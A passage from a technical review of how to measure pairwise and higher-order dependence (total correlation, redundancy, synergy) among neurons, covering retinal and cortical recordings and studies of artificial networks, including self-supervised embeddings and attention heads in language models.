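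A score calculated from the whole correlation matrix can still miss dependence if it gives very small eigenvalues almost no weight, as the effective rank that Costa and colleagues use does. For the noisy sum, the effective rank is 99.7, compared with 101 for independent neurons. As the noise approaches zero, one eigenvalue also approaches zero. This makes T grow without limit because T depends on the determinant, but the effective rank stays above 99.

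Regression has the advantage of giving a result for each neuron, but these results can't be added up. In the noisy sum, the other neurons explain 99% of the variance of the sum neuron and about 50% of the variance of each of the hundred neurons it sums. Once an engineer removes the sum neuron, the figure for each of the hundred falls to zero. To find out how many neurons can be spared, the engineer has to repeat the regression after each removal.

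A regression also needs to be tested on new data. When fitted to 32,768 rows, a regression on 14,335 unrelated neurons would explain about 44% of a neuron's variance in those rows by chance, and none in new rows.

### Gaussian units and parity

The determinant formula for T is exact only if the activations are jointly Gaussian, so one idea is to train networks whose activations are closer to Gaussian. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, add a step that reshapes the distribution of each unit separately. For values of h that are zero or higher, the step replaces h with

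$$\frac{(1+h)^\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

The method replaces a nonnegative value h with ln(1 + h) if λ is zero, and uses a similar formula for negative values. It chooses λ to make the result as close to Gaussian as possible. During training, it also adds Gaussian noise.

Eftekhari and Papyan argue that making individual units more Gaussian should make them more independent, on the explicit condition that it also brings the whole layer closer to a joint Gaussian. Their argument relies on the fact that, if each unit is Gaussian and the correlations are fixed, the units are least dependent when they are jointly Gaussian.

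However, the reshaping step can't change T by itself, because it applies a strictly increasing function to each unit. The noise is switched off after training, so any lasting gain in independence must come from the network learning different weights. Correlation is a poor test for such a gain, because Gaussianizing each neuron can raise correlation while T stays the same, as in the earlier example of two neurons that output exponentials of Gaussian variables. Eftekhari and Papyan report better accuracy, such as 75.3% instead of 71.5% for an image classifier on ImageNet, but accuracy doesn't measure dependence between units.

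Pairwise scores can miss dependence even when each neuron is Gaussian. In the earlier parity example, where three Gaussian neurons always have an even number of negative values, T is 0.69 nats, but pair scores, the determinant formula and a pairwise model all give zero. A linear regression of one neuron on the other two also explains none of its variance.

A non-linear regression can find this dependence, because the signs of two neurons determine the sign of the third. The best possible prediction explains 64% of the third neuron's variance. A linear regression explains 26% if it includes the product of the other two neurons as an extra input. But a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million such products for each neuron predicted, and a rule involving ten neurons would require products of nine.

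## Pairwise models of recorded brain cells

A parity rule can't be detected by looking at pairs of neurons, but we can't learn from constructed examples how often such rules occur. Neuroscientists have looked for them in recordings of brain cells. In small groups of cells, they can measure the total correlation T directly and calculate how much of it a pairwise model accounts for.

### Ten cells from the retina

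Brain cells communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, while a salamander's retina responded to films of natural scenes. They cut the recording into 20-millisecond bins and wrote 1 if a cell spiked during a bin and 0 if it didn't. Each bin is a row in an activation table, and a group of ten cells produces one ten-digit binary word per bin.

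Ninety percent of the pairwise correlations lay between −0.02 and 0.1. For most pairs, the assumption of independence is accurate to within a few percent, but it is badly wrong for the whole group. Ten of the 40 cells spiked in the same bin several times a minute, while independent cells would do so about once every three weeks. The assumption also greatly overestimated how often some words occur. In one group of ten cells, it predicted that a particular word with two spikes would occur about 1,200 times an hour, but the word occurred three times.

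An hour of recording contains 180,000 bins, enough to estimate the probabilities of all 1,024 possible words and calculate the total correlation, T, from them. Schneidman and colleagues then fitted a pairwise maximum-entropy model and divided the connected information of order 2 by T. Across 250 groups, the pairwise model captured about 90% of T, and the share was higher in groups with a larger T. The results were similar for guinea pig retinas, and the share was over 95% for cortical neurons grown in a dish.

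They also tested whether the film alone could explain the dependence. If each cell responds to the film separately, the cells are independent once we know which frame is showing. A model built on this assumption captured less of T than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups, even though it needed about 10,000 parameters and the pairwise model needed only 55.

### How weak correlations add up

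When correlations are weak, T is approximately the sum of the mutual informations of all the pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of cells, N, while the sum of the separate entropies grows in proportion to N. T therefore becomes a larger share of the total entropy as N increases. In groups of up to 15 retinal cells, T grew as N to the power 1.98, very close to N squared.

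In the pairwise model, with silence coded as 0 and a spike as 1, a coupling of J between two cells means that a spike in one multiplies the odds of a spike in the other by $e^J$, with the rest of the group held fixed. Two cells in one group had a coupling equivalent to J = 0.52, which gives a factor of about 1.7. If nine cells each had this coupling to a tenth, simultaneous spikes in all nine would multiply the tenth cell's odds of spiking by about 108.

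The same two cells had a correlation of only −0.005. A third cell had a positive coupling with one of them and a negative coupling with the other, which cancelled the effect of their direct coupling. About 40% of all triplets contained such conflicting couplings. A score computed from these two cells alone would have missed their coupling, although the model that revealed it used only pairwise statistics.

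Schneidman and colleagues extrapolated the growth of T to larger groups. At about 200 cells, T would equal the sum of the separate entropies, so the joint entropy would be zero and the group would be frozen in one state. They didn't expect literal freezing, but predicted that groups of this size would be strongly ordered. If T grows with the square of the number of cells, the joint entropy would peak at about 100 cells and then fall. This is impossible, because adding a cell can never reduce the joint entropy of a group, so the extrapolation must fail well before 200 cells.

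### The problem with small groups

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that a pairwise model's success in a small group of cells gives almost no information about how well it will fit larger groups. They measured the misfit Δ, the share of the total correlation T that the model leaves out, so a model that captures 90% of T has Δ = 0.1.

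Let δ be the average probability that a cell spikes in a bin. If spikes are rare, the probability that two particular cells spike together is proportional to δ², and for three cells it is proportional to δ³. Most of T comes from pairs, so T grows as N(N − 1)δ². The pairwise model reproduces every pair exactly, so its largest errors involve triplets and grow as N(N − 1)(N − 2)δ³. Dividing the error by T gives

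$$\Delta \approx c\,(N-2)\,\delta,$$

where c depends on the correlations among pairs and triplets but not on N or δ. The formula holds when Nδ is much smaller than 1. In this range the misfit is small for nearly any distribution, simply because three cells rarely spike together.

The groups of ten retinal cells had an Nδ of about 0.35, so δ was about 0.035 and the formula should stop working at around 1/δ, or 29 cells. If a misfit of 0.1 at ten cells kept growing in proportion to N − 2, the model would miss nearly half of T at 40 cells. The misfit could also level off, and which will happen can't be predicted from the small groups.

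It is less certain how far this objection applies to the retinal data. Roudi and colleagues tested their formula on simulated cells with three-way interactions. It was accurate for groups of up to ten when δ was 0.024, but failed at every group size when δ was 0.037. The retinal groups had a δ of about 0.035, close to the value at which the formula failed. *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009) also reports that in groups of ten or more cells, pairwise interactions are too strong to treat as small disturbances of an independent system. The 90% may therefore reflect more than the rarity of spikes, although we still can't infer from it what happens in a group of 100.

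Shorter bins make spikes rarer and improve the fit, but they also make neighbouring bins more dependent on each other. The standard pairwise model treats bins as independent, so it may describe the sequence of activity badly even when it fits each moment well. Roudi and colleagues cite a study of cortical neurons in which this happened. They also show that small groups can be informative if each cell interacts only with K neighbours, because the relevant quantity is then Kδ, which doesn't grow with the size of the population.

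Pairwise models can also fit well for generic reasons when interactions are strong. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) finds that they approximate strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well. It leaves open whether this explains the fits to biological data, but a good fit is weak evidence that the cells have any special organization.

### Nearby cells in the cortex

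Ohiorhenuan, Mechler and colleagues (2010), in *Sparse coding and high-order correlations in fine-scale cortical networks*, found that a pairwise model could fail even in groups of three to six cells. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized macaques while showing random checkerboards. For cells more than 300 micrometres apart, the model fitted 79 of 80 triplets well. For closer cells, it fitted poorly in 5 of 23 triplets and 10 of 15 larger groups.

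A fit counted as poor if one minute of data was at least 32 times more likely under the observed distribution than under the model. This is a difference of 5 bits per minute, or about 0.001 bits per bin. Total correlation (T) is also small when spikes are rare, so we can't infer from these failures what share of T the model missed. A pairwise model can capture 90% of T and still fail this test, given enough data.

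Recording error is a particular concern for nearby cells. Ohiorhenuan and colleagues used tetrodes, probes that pick up several cells at once but can't separate spikes that arrive within 1.2 milliseconds of each other. They corrected for the missing events by scaling up the number of joint spikes. With 10-millisecond bins, the correction raised counts of two-cell events by 29% and more than doubled counts of three-cell events. They report that their conclusions are robust to such errors, but the correction was largest for the groups in which they found higher-order structure.

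They also considered whether the apparent higher-order structure was only a mixture, with the checkerboard switching the cells between two states that each had pairwise dependence. They split the data by whether the most informative pixel was on or off. If switching by that pixel had caused the poor fits, the model should have fitted both halves better. It typically fitted one half better and the other worse.

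Shared input is another possible source of higher-order dependence. *Modeling Higher-Order Correlations within Cortical Microcolumns* reports that a dichotomized Gaussian fitted ten-cell groups in cat visual cortex better than the pairwise maximum-entropy model did. A dichotomized Gaussian draws correlated Gaussian variables and turns each one that exceeds a threshold into a spike. Researchers can fit it using only pairwise statistics, but the thresholds also produce higher-order dependence. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, found the same effect in a more realistic model, in which neurons accumulate a common fluctuating input until they spike.

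### A hundred cells and natural films

In *Sparse low-order interaction network underlies a highly correlated and learnable neural population*, Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2011) moved from ten retinal cells to about a hundred. For a salamander retina's responses to natural films, the pairwise model predicted most rare words well but misestimated the most common ones. It fitted very well when the stimulus was white noise, which has no spatial or temporal structure. Doubling the bin width to 40 milliseconds made the fit to natural films worse, as one would expect from the formula of Roudi and colleagues.

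To find the missing interactions, Ganmor and colleagues used only words that occurred often enough for a reliable estimate. Suppose that α is the term for one cell, β the term for a pair and 1/Z the probability that every cell is silent. The probability that only cell 1 spikes gives α₁, and the probability that only cells 1 and 2 spike then gives

$$\beta_{12} = \ln P(1,1,0,\dots,0)+\ln Z-\alpha_1-\alpha_2.$$

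Terms for three or more cells are derived in the same way. For 99 cells, the method found hundreds of pairwise and three-way interactions, tens of four-way interactions and one five-way interaction. With 450 parameters, it already predicted the observed words more accurately than the pairwise model did with almost 5,000.

The probabilities of all possible words need not add up to 1, so the result is not a proper probability distribution and doesn't provide a value of T or the share that higher orders contribute. With 99 cells, there are more than 10²⁹ possible words, so nobody can calculate T by counting them either.

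The higher-order interactions depended on the stimulus and were most important when the whole retina saw the same changing brightness. Most of the interactions for these stimuli disappeared when Ganmor and colleagues shuffled each cell's responses between repeats of a film. Shuffling preserves only the dependence caused by the film, so the retina's own circuits must also contribute to the interactions.

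Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, studied up to 120 retinal cells and found that the pairwise model needed an extra term in groups of 40 or more. They added one that depends on K, the total number of cells that spike in a bin:

$$P(x)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}x_i x_j+V(K)\Big)$$

The V(K) term in this "K-pairwise" model needs only one number for each possible value of K, whereas a separate term for every triplet in a group of 120 cells would require 280,840 numbers. Tkačik and colleagues report that the model gives an excellent account of the data. V(K) could reproduce a parity rule for the whole population, because that parity depends only on K, but it couldn't reproduce one that applied to just three of the 120 cells.

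### Predicting one neuron from many

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, asked how well other neurons predict a given neuron if each contributes separately. The maximum-entropy model for this is a logistic regression of one neuron on the others. For each neuron, an algorithm picked the most useful inputs one at a time, until the model also predicted the neuron's correlations with all the neurons it had left out. The table gives the results for the median neuron:

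| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs needed | Entropy explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

In the hippocampus, the best single input explained only 17% of the median neuron's entropy, and 15 inputs explained half. This resembles the earlier example of a neuron that sums a hundred others. A researcher who compared each neuron only with its best single input would greatly underestimate how predictable it was, but a model without interactions between inputs comes close to predicting it fully.

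If separate contributions explain 90% of a neuron's entropy, interactions between inputs can explain at most the other 10%. The models also predicted 99.85% of the sampled triplet correlations in the hippocampus to within experimental error. This is consistent with the failures Ganmor and colleagues found. A group of 99 cells has 156,849 triplets, and deviations too small to detect in any one triplet can together change the probabilities of whole words, as weak pairwise correlations do.

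The 90% describes how well the other neurons predict each neuron, which depends on the dual total correlation as well as T, so it is not a share of T either. Choosing 214 inputs from 1,484 candidates also risks overfitting, which would inflate the explained share. Lynn limits this risk by using the smallest sufficient set of inputs, and reports that the results hold with less data and at different times in the recording.

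### Synergy between weakly connected neurons

In *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information*, Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues (2020) analysed 169 channels recorded from a macaque as it judged which way dots were moving. Earlier researchers had sorted the neurons by whether their activity carried information about the animal's decision. The O-information of the whole population peaked about 400 milliseconds after the signal to respond, meaning the balance shifted towards redundancy. Neurons that carried no information about the decision showed no such change as a group.

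Stramaglia and colleagues then measured how well groups of neurons predicted a decision-related neuron's activity at the next moment, beyond what its own recent activity predicted. Individually, the uninformative neurons added almost nothing to the prediction. But as the groups grew, these neurons became the most common members of the most synergistic groups. In a detailed test of one target neuron, the largest statistically significant synergistic group had five members.

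These calculations assumed a Gaussian copula, so the synergy is of a kind that can occur in Gaussian variables without interactions among three or more of them.

### Redundancy about a stimulus

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, followed neurons in visual area V4 over weeks while two monkeys learned to tell orientations apart. They measured linear Fisher information, which describes how precisely a weighted sum of the neurons' responses can detect a small change in the stimulus. If f′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the responses to a fixed stimulus, this information is

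$$I = f'^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} f'.$$

They shuffled trials separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations, and defined redundancy as the information in the shuffled responses minus the information in the real ones. Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training. By the end, about 50% of the average neuron's information was redundant. The average noise correlation, which is the correlation between two neurons' responses to the same stimulus, did not change systematically.

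Noise correlations can average close to zero and still remove most of a population's information about a stimulus. Suppose 50 neurons respond more as the stimulus changes and 50 respond less, all by the same amount. Their noise correlations are 0.1 between neurons of the same type and −0.1 between neurons of opposite types, so the average correlation is about −0.001. But the shared noise tends to raise the responses of one type while lowering those of the other, just as a real change in the stimulus would. As a result, the population has 91% less information about the stimulus than it would if the noise were independent.

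This redundancy differs from T because correlated noise that doesn't resemble a change in the stimulus can raise T without making the neurons redundant about orientation. Still, in the V4 data, an average of pair scores stayed roughly constant while a joint measure rose. The increase depended on what the monkeys were doing, since redundancy in the same neurons didn't consistently rise with learning when the monkeys passively viewed stimuli on the same day. The total information in the recorded neurons increased with learning in three of the four training periods, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons were sharing information about the stimulus.

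### From brain cells to artificial neurons

The main lesson for artificial networks is to test pairwise models on large groups. The formula of Roudi and colleagues applies to any on/off variables that are rarely on, including the features of a sparse autoencoder. Nine features that are each active on one input in 700 have an Nδ of 0.013, so a pairwise model would fit them well almost regardless of how they interact. In a layer of 14,336 neurons that are each on for 10% of inputs, Nδ is 1,434, and a good fit in a small group would not reliably show that the model fits the whole layer.

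The results from natural films also suggest using realistic inputs. Testing a language model only on random tokens might show less higher-order dependence than testing it on ordinary text, just as white noise produced less in the retina than natural films did.

The 90% figure is for binary words and doesn't apply to continuous activations, where a model fitted to correlations can miss dependence between pairs. Thresholding the activations into on/off values avoids this problem, but it can create higher-order dependence that wasn't there before, as it does when the activations are jointly Gaussian.

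Brain cells also differ from artificial units in that their responses to the same stimulus vary, so part of their dependence remains after we account for the stimulus. In an artificial network, the input normally determines every unit's activity, so all of T comes from differences between inputs. The model of separate responses that did worse in the retina is therefore exactly right for such a network, but the dependence across inputs may or may not be pairwise.

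Researchers who study artificial networks can read every activation without mistaking one neuron for another or losing simultaneous events. Ganmor and colleagues recorded only some of the cells in their patch of retina, and they note that unrecorded cells could produce interactions that don't correspond to physical connections. An interpretability researcher can avoid this problem within a layer by including every neuron in it. An hour of retinal recording gives 180,000 rows, while a language model can easily produce millions. Drawing each row from a different text also avoids the dependence between neighbouring time bins in a recording.

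## Joint measures applied to artificial networks

Researchers can record every neuron in a layer of an artificial network, so they can measure how well all the other neurons together predict each one. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that turn a photograph into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers (features) that a simple classifier can use to recognize what the photograph shows.

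These networks learned by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The training program makes two randomly altered versions of each image and rewards the network for giving both the same output. A network could earn this reward by giving every image the same output, so the training method also has to prevent that. One method, Barlow Twins, does so by penalizing correlations. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature i of one version and feature j of the other, Barlow Twins minimizes

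$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty involves only pairs of features. Zollikofer and colleagues wanted to know how much redundancy it leaves behind, and whether removing more would improve the embeddings.

### Linear and non-linear redundancy

Their pair score is the average absolute covariance. Because they scale every feature to variance 1, this is the average absolute correlation over all pairs. They compare it with linear redundancy, the share of a feature's variance that a linear regression on all the other features explains:

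$$\mathrm{LR}_j = 1-\min_b E\Big[\big(X_j-\sum_{i\neq j} b_i X_i\big)^2\Big]$$

Non-linear redundancy is defined in the same way, but with a small neural network instead of the regression. The value of each measure for a whole embedding is its average over the features.

If one feature is the scaled sum of 511 independent ones, like the summing neuron described earlier, the linear redundancy is 1 but the average absolute covariance is only 0.00017. Zollikofer and colleagues prove that this average can't exceed the square root of the linear redundancy, and that each is zero only when the other is. The average therefore rules out linear redundancy only when it is exactly zero.

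For jointly Gaussian features, the mutual information between one feature and all the others is −½ ln(1 − LR), where LR is that feature's linear redundancy. The sum over all features is T + B, the total correlation plus the dual total correlation. Linear redundancy can therefore be high even in groups that count as synergistic by O-information, such as the noisy sum.

The paper's Corollary 3.5 states that zero linear redundancy implies zero non-linear redundancy, but its proof gives a counterexample, so the statement is presumably missing a "not". In the counterexample, X and Y are independent standard Gaussians and Z = ½(X² − Y²). All the correlations are zero, but X and Y determine Z. The proof gives the non-linear redundancy as 1, but the correct value is 1/3, because only Z can be predicted from the other two variables. Y and Z determine X² but not the sign of X, so the best prediction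 of X is always zero, and the same is true of Y.

Even a non-linear redundancy of zero doesn't prove independence, because it measures only how well one can predict a feature's average value. Suppose two neurons each take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, always with the same magnitude but with unrelated signs. They share 1 bit of information, but the average value of one is zero whatever the value of the other.

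### Projector depth and average covariance

To measure redundancy, Zollikofer and colleagues picked a random fifth of the 512 features. For each one, they trained a predictor on 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. Because they tested on new images, overfitting lowers the measured redundancy instead of raising it. For CIFAR-10, they used the 10,000 images of the test set, so each predictor learned from 8,000. The neural network predictor had about 74,000 weights and a fixed number of training steps, so it may well have missed some of the non-linear dependence.

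During training, a stack of layers called the projector sits between the embedding and the penalty computation. Researchers remove the projector after training. Zollikofer and colleagues varied the number of projector layers and measured the redundancy of the resulting embeddings. With more layers, linear and non-linear redundancy both fell clearly, while the average absolute covariance showed no clear trend. They report similar results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two other sets of photographs.

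This is direct evidence from trained networks that an average of pair scores can miss a change in joint redundancy. Averaging alone can hide such a change, even without any interaction among three or more features. For example, the two earlier groups of a hundred Gaussian neurons both have an average correlation of 0.1, but the linear redundancy is 0.09 when all pairs have the same correlation and 0.50 when the neurons form five separate blocks.

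The average absolute covariance was more useful in other comparisons. Across different training methods and all three datasets, it had a correlation of 0.90 with linear redundancy, which in turn had a correlation of 0.94 with non-linear redundancy. Ranking these networks by average absolute covariance would therefore have given a similar order to ranking them by redundancy. If the datasets differ in redundancy, some of this agreement reflects the datasets rather than the training methods.

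Non-linear redundancy was also higher than linear redundancy, so these embeddings contain dependence that a linear regression misses. The order of that dependence is unknown, because the neural network could be using a rule that involves several features at once or only curved relations between pairs, like that between X and X². A model that adds up a separate curve for each of the other features would distinguish the two cases, because it can fit curved pairwise relations but not parity.

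At a given level of average covariance, linear redundancy was higher on test images than on training images. Non-linear redundancy was also higher on test images at a given level of linear redundancy.

### Training against redundancy

Zollikofer and colleagues also replaced the correlation penalty with a competition between the main network and a predictor, an idea that Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. The predictor learns to predict a random half of the features from the other half. The main network learns to make this prediction fail while still giving both versions of an image the same output.

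They tried linear and non-linear predictors. The table gives the percentage of images that a linear classifier then identified correctly from the embedding:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.7 | 34.1 | 50.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 92.2 | 70.9 | 80.3 |
| Linear predictor, exact solution | 92.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| Linear predictor, gradual training | 90.4 | 67.7 | 76.2 |
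| Non-linear predictor, three layers | 86.7 | 47.7 | 64.3 |

The exact linear predictor did about as well as Barlow Twins, and the non-linear one did much worse. Training with the non-linear predictor also removed less redundancy than training with the linear one. Its low accuracy therefore shows that this form of training worked poorly, and we can't infer from it whether removing non-linear redundancy would help or hurt accuracy.

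The random masking may be part of the problem. In a group of three features that obey a parity rule, the predictor can recover a hidden feature only if both of the others are visible, which happens a quarter of the time. In a group of ten, all nine others are visible only once in 512 attempts. The main network therefore gets little training signal to remove high-order dependence, even if the predictor is powerful enough to use it.

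Among networks trained with Barlow Twins or the exact linear predictor, those with less linear redundancy were more accurate on all three datasets. But with the linear predictor, accuracy fell sharply once the strength of the redundancy penalty, λ, exceeded 0.25, because training then put too little weight on giving both versions of an image the same output.

The relationship was weaker across a wider set of training methods. Linear redundancy was unrelated to accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (p = 0.79 and 0.93), but on ImageNet-100 the more accurate methods had less of it. Zollikofer and colleagues note that the four methods that beat their own (BYOL, NNCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg) all had less redundant embeddings, and conclude that good methods reduce redundancy even when they aren't explicitly trained to. Only BYOL is a good example of this, because Barlow Twins and VICReg penalize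 correlations directly, and NNCLR's advantage was 0.05 percentage points on one dataset, well below the 0.31-point standard deviation between training runs.

### Dropout and total correlation

Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, estimated T itself in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They used the hidden-factor method, CorEx, in a linear version that assumes the activations are Gaussian.

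They sorted the images into clusters of similar digits and analysed each cluster separately, because neurons may depend on one another in different ways for different digits. In a test on artificial data with two well-separated clusters and different groups of related variables in each, clustering first raised the score for recovering those groups from 0.60 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

Their main use of T was to study dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons at each step, here half of them. A network trained in this way can't rely on any single neuron, so one would expect it to store the same information in several. Kerby and colleagues trained ten pairs of networks, each pair with the same starting weights, and used dropout in one network of each pair. They then added up the T that the first five factors explained in each layer, presumably in nats:

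| Layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, first | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Two-layer network, second | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three-layer network, first | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Three-layer network, second | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Three-layer network, third | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled the explained T in every layer except the first, where the explained T fell slightly. Kerby and colleagues suggest that first-layer neurons detect simple pixel patterns, and that duplicating these does little to help the network.

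The differences are large compared with the variation between networks, but the absolute values should be read with caution because they come from a single cluster of about 540 images. With that many images and 200 independent neurons, the full Gaussian formula would give a T of about 20 nats from sampling noise alone, and a five-factor fit would include some of this spurious dependence. Using only five factors could also exaggerate the effect of dropout, if dropout concentrates the dependence in fewer factors instead of increasing it.

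The cluster consists mostly of fours and nines, and this mixture also affects T because a good classifier separates the two digits more clearly in later layers. If the difference between a four and a nine accounts for half of each neuron's variance in a layer of 200, the Gaussian formula gives 67 nats from this difference alone. The growth of T with depth may therefore largely reflect this separation. Repeating the measurement on fours alone would show how much dependence remains without the difference between the digits.

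### Deleting groups of neurons

Kerby and colleagues then used the factors to choose neurons to delete. They ran CorEx on a layer's 200 activations together with the network's scores for the ten digits, to see which digits each factor related to. For the cluster of fours and nines, the strongest factor in the first layer was associated with the score for "four". They deleted the 50 neurons that shared the most information with this factor.

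Accuracy fell substantially on the three clusters that contain many fours and nines, where it had been 98% to 99%, and hardly changed on almost all the others. Deleting 80 of the 200 neurons in the second layer had a similarly selective effect. Deleting the top 50 neurons of a second factor in the first layer had a less selective effect, because it also reduced accuracy on sixes. Deleting neurons from that factor's counterpart in the second layer had little effect.

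The published workshop paper, Kerby, White and Moon's *Learning Local Higher-Order Interactions with Total Correlation*, repeats these deletions but leaves out the dropout comparison. In it, the researchers also shifted the activations of the first group and used a separate network to turn the result back into an image. The shift changed the curve at the top left of a four and made it look more like a nine.

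These experiments show that the groups have a specific function, but not that a joint measure was needed to find them. Kerby and colleagues didn't compare their groups with random ones, or with the 50 neurons that correlate most strongly with the score for "four". Selecting neurons by that correlation might have produced much the same group. Kerby and colleagues also deleted a fixed number of neurons at once, whereas deleting them gradually would test whether the group is redundant. If its members duplicate each other, the first deletions should do little harm and the last ones a lot.

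### Synergy about the label

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) used the O-information to study groups of neurons together with the correct label. They trained 20 networks to recognize handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In each layer, they searched for the groups with the highest and lowest O-information by checking all 38,760 groups of six neurons and then enlarging the best ones one neuron at a time.

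The first layer was mostly redundant, and the last was mostly synergistic. Clauw and colleagues interpret this as a shift from general features, such as edges, to features specialized for the decision. An earlier study based on the mutual information of single neurons had found redundancy in the last layers. Clauw and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that pairwise measures are inadequate.

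Their estimates use less joint information than this argument suggests. They converted each variable to a Gaussian and applied the Gaussian formula, so the result depends only on pairwise correlations. As with the noisy sum, a negative value in the last layer may therefore mean only that different neurons provide different evidence about the digit.

Another problem is that Clauw and colleagues appear to treat the label as a number from 0 to 9, although the order of the digits has no meaning for this task. Suppose one neuron is on only for zeros and another only for fours. Each provides 0.47 bits of information about the label. But the first has a correlation of −0.52 with the number and the second only −0.06, so a Gaussian formula would give a value near zero for the neuron for fours.

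To test whether the synergistic groups mattered, they reset the networks to their initial weights and retrained only the neurons in those groups, keeping the others frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they retrained neurons chosen at random or by their individual mutual information with the label, and those two methods did about equally well. Choosing neurons as a group therefore helped. The neurons with the highest individual scores may all carry the same information, while a synergistic group has to include different kinds. A method that penalized correlated pairs might do as well, but they didn't test one. They describe the small size of the networks as a main limitation.

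### Pairs of attention heads

The largest study of synergy and redundancy in language models compares attention heads two at a time. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded every head in models from four families as the models wrote 100-token responses to a range of prompts. They reduced each head's output at each token to one number, the length of its output vector. For one model, they did the same with experts, which are alternative MLPs that the model chooses among, using only a few for each token.

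For each pair of heads, they used an extension of partial information decomposition to divide the information that the pair's present state provides about its next state. Each of the four usual parts (redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, and synergistic) can turn into any of the four at the next token, which gives 16 parts. They defined redundancy as information that is redundant at both tokens, and synergy as information that is synergistic at both. They averaged each head's values over all the pairs that included it, then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

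Heads in the middle layers had the highest scores in all the models, and heads in the early and late layers had the lowest. In Pythia-1B, a model with saved versions from throughout its training, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a "synergistic core" and compare them with regions of the human brain that show a similar pattern.

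The scores are relative. The rank differences always average zero, so some heads in any model will appear synergistic, even if redundancy is much greater than synergy for every pair. Riedl and Rosas (Rosas also worked on this study) point out that the results reflect pairwise synergy, not interactions in larger groups.

The choice of redundancy measure may be a more serious problem. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used minimum mutual information (MMI). Suppose two heads are independent, but each one's present value provides I nats about its own next value. Together they provide 2I nats about the pair's next state. Under MMI, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either head now and either head next, which is zero. But MMI counts I nats of their information about the pair's next state as redundant, as in the earlier example of two independent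 bits.

Solving the equations for all 16 parts gives a persistent synergy of 2I. Four other parts equal I, four equal −I, and the rest are zero. For Gaussian values with a correlation of 0.5 from one token to the next, I is 0.14 nats, so two unrelated heads would have a measured synergy of 0.29 nats. The middle layers may therefore contain heads that work together, or heads that vary more independently than those in the outer layers. Shifting one head's record by a random number of tokens would help distinguish these explanations, because it largely preserves each head's own pattern over time but removes any relation between the two.

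Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring heads matter more. Switching off heads in order of their score changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the top 25% of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. They then trained a small mathematics model further by reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads. Updating the most synergistic half improved the model more than updating a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

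Both explanations of the scores are consistent with these results. If a head has no close substitute, removing it should do more harm, whether or not it takes part in synergy. High-scoring heads are also mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen ones come from the whole model, so the experiments may partly show that middle layers matter more for mathematics. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would remove this difference. The reinforcement learning result is based on five runs per condition, and the researchers selected each run's best late checkpoint using the same benchmark on which they report results.

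Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B using the same kind of pair scores, so their results don't settle what the scores mean. When they measured only the MLP contributions, however, the score rose gradually towards the later middle layers instead of forming a distinct peak.

They also report a joint measure, the intrinsic dimension of each layer's running state, which uses the distances between neighbouring data points to estimate how many independent directions the states vary in locally. It was lower in the middle layers. For a fixed number of coordinates, a lower intrinsic dimension generally means stronger dependence among them at fine scales. So the running state appears to be more constrained in the same layers where the pair scores suggest less redundancy between heads. These results are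 compatible because they concern different variables, the length of a head's output and the coordinates of the running state. A description of a layer as "redundant" or "synergistic" therefore has to specify which variables were measured.

### A study of head triples

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports that every group of three attention heads tested in BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model was redundant. For each of 500 mathematics word problems, Bouchaffra recorded the sequence of tokens that a head attended to most strongly and treated the whole sequence as one symbol.

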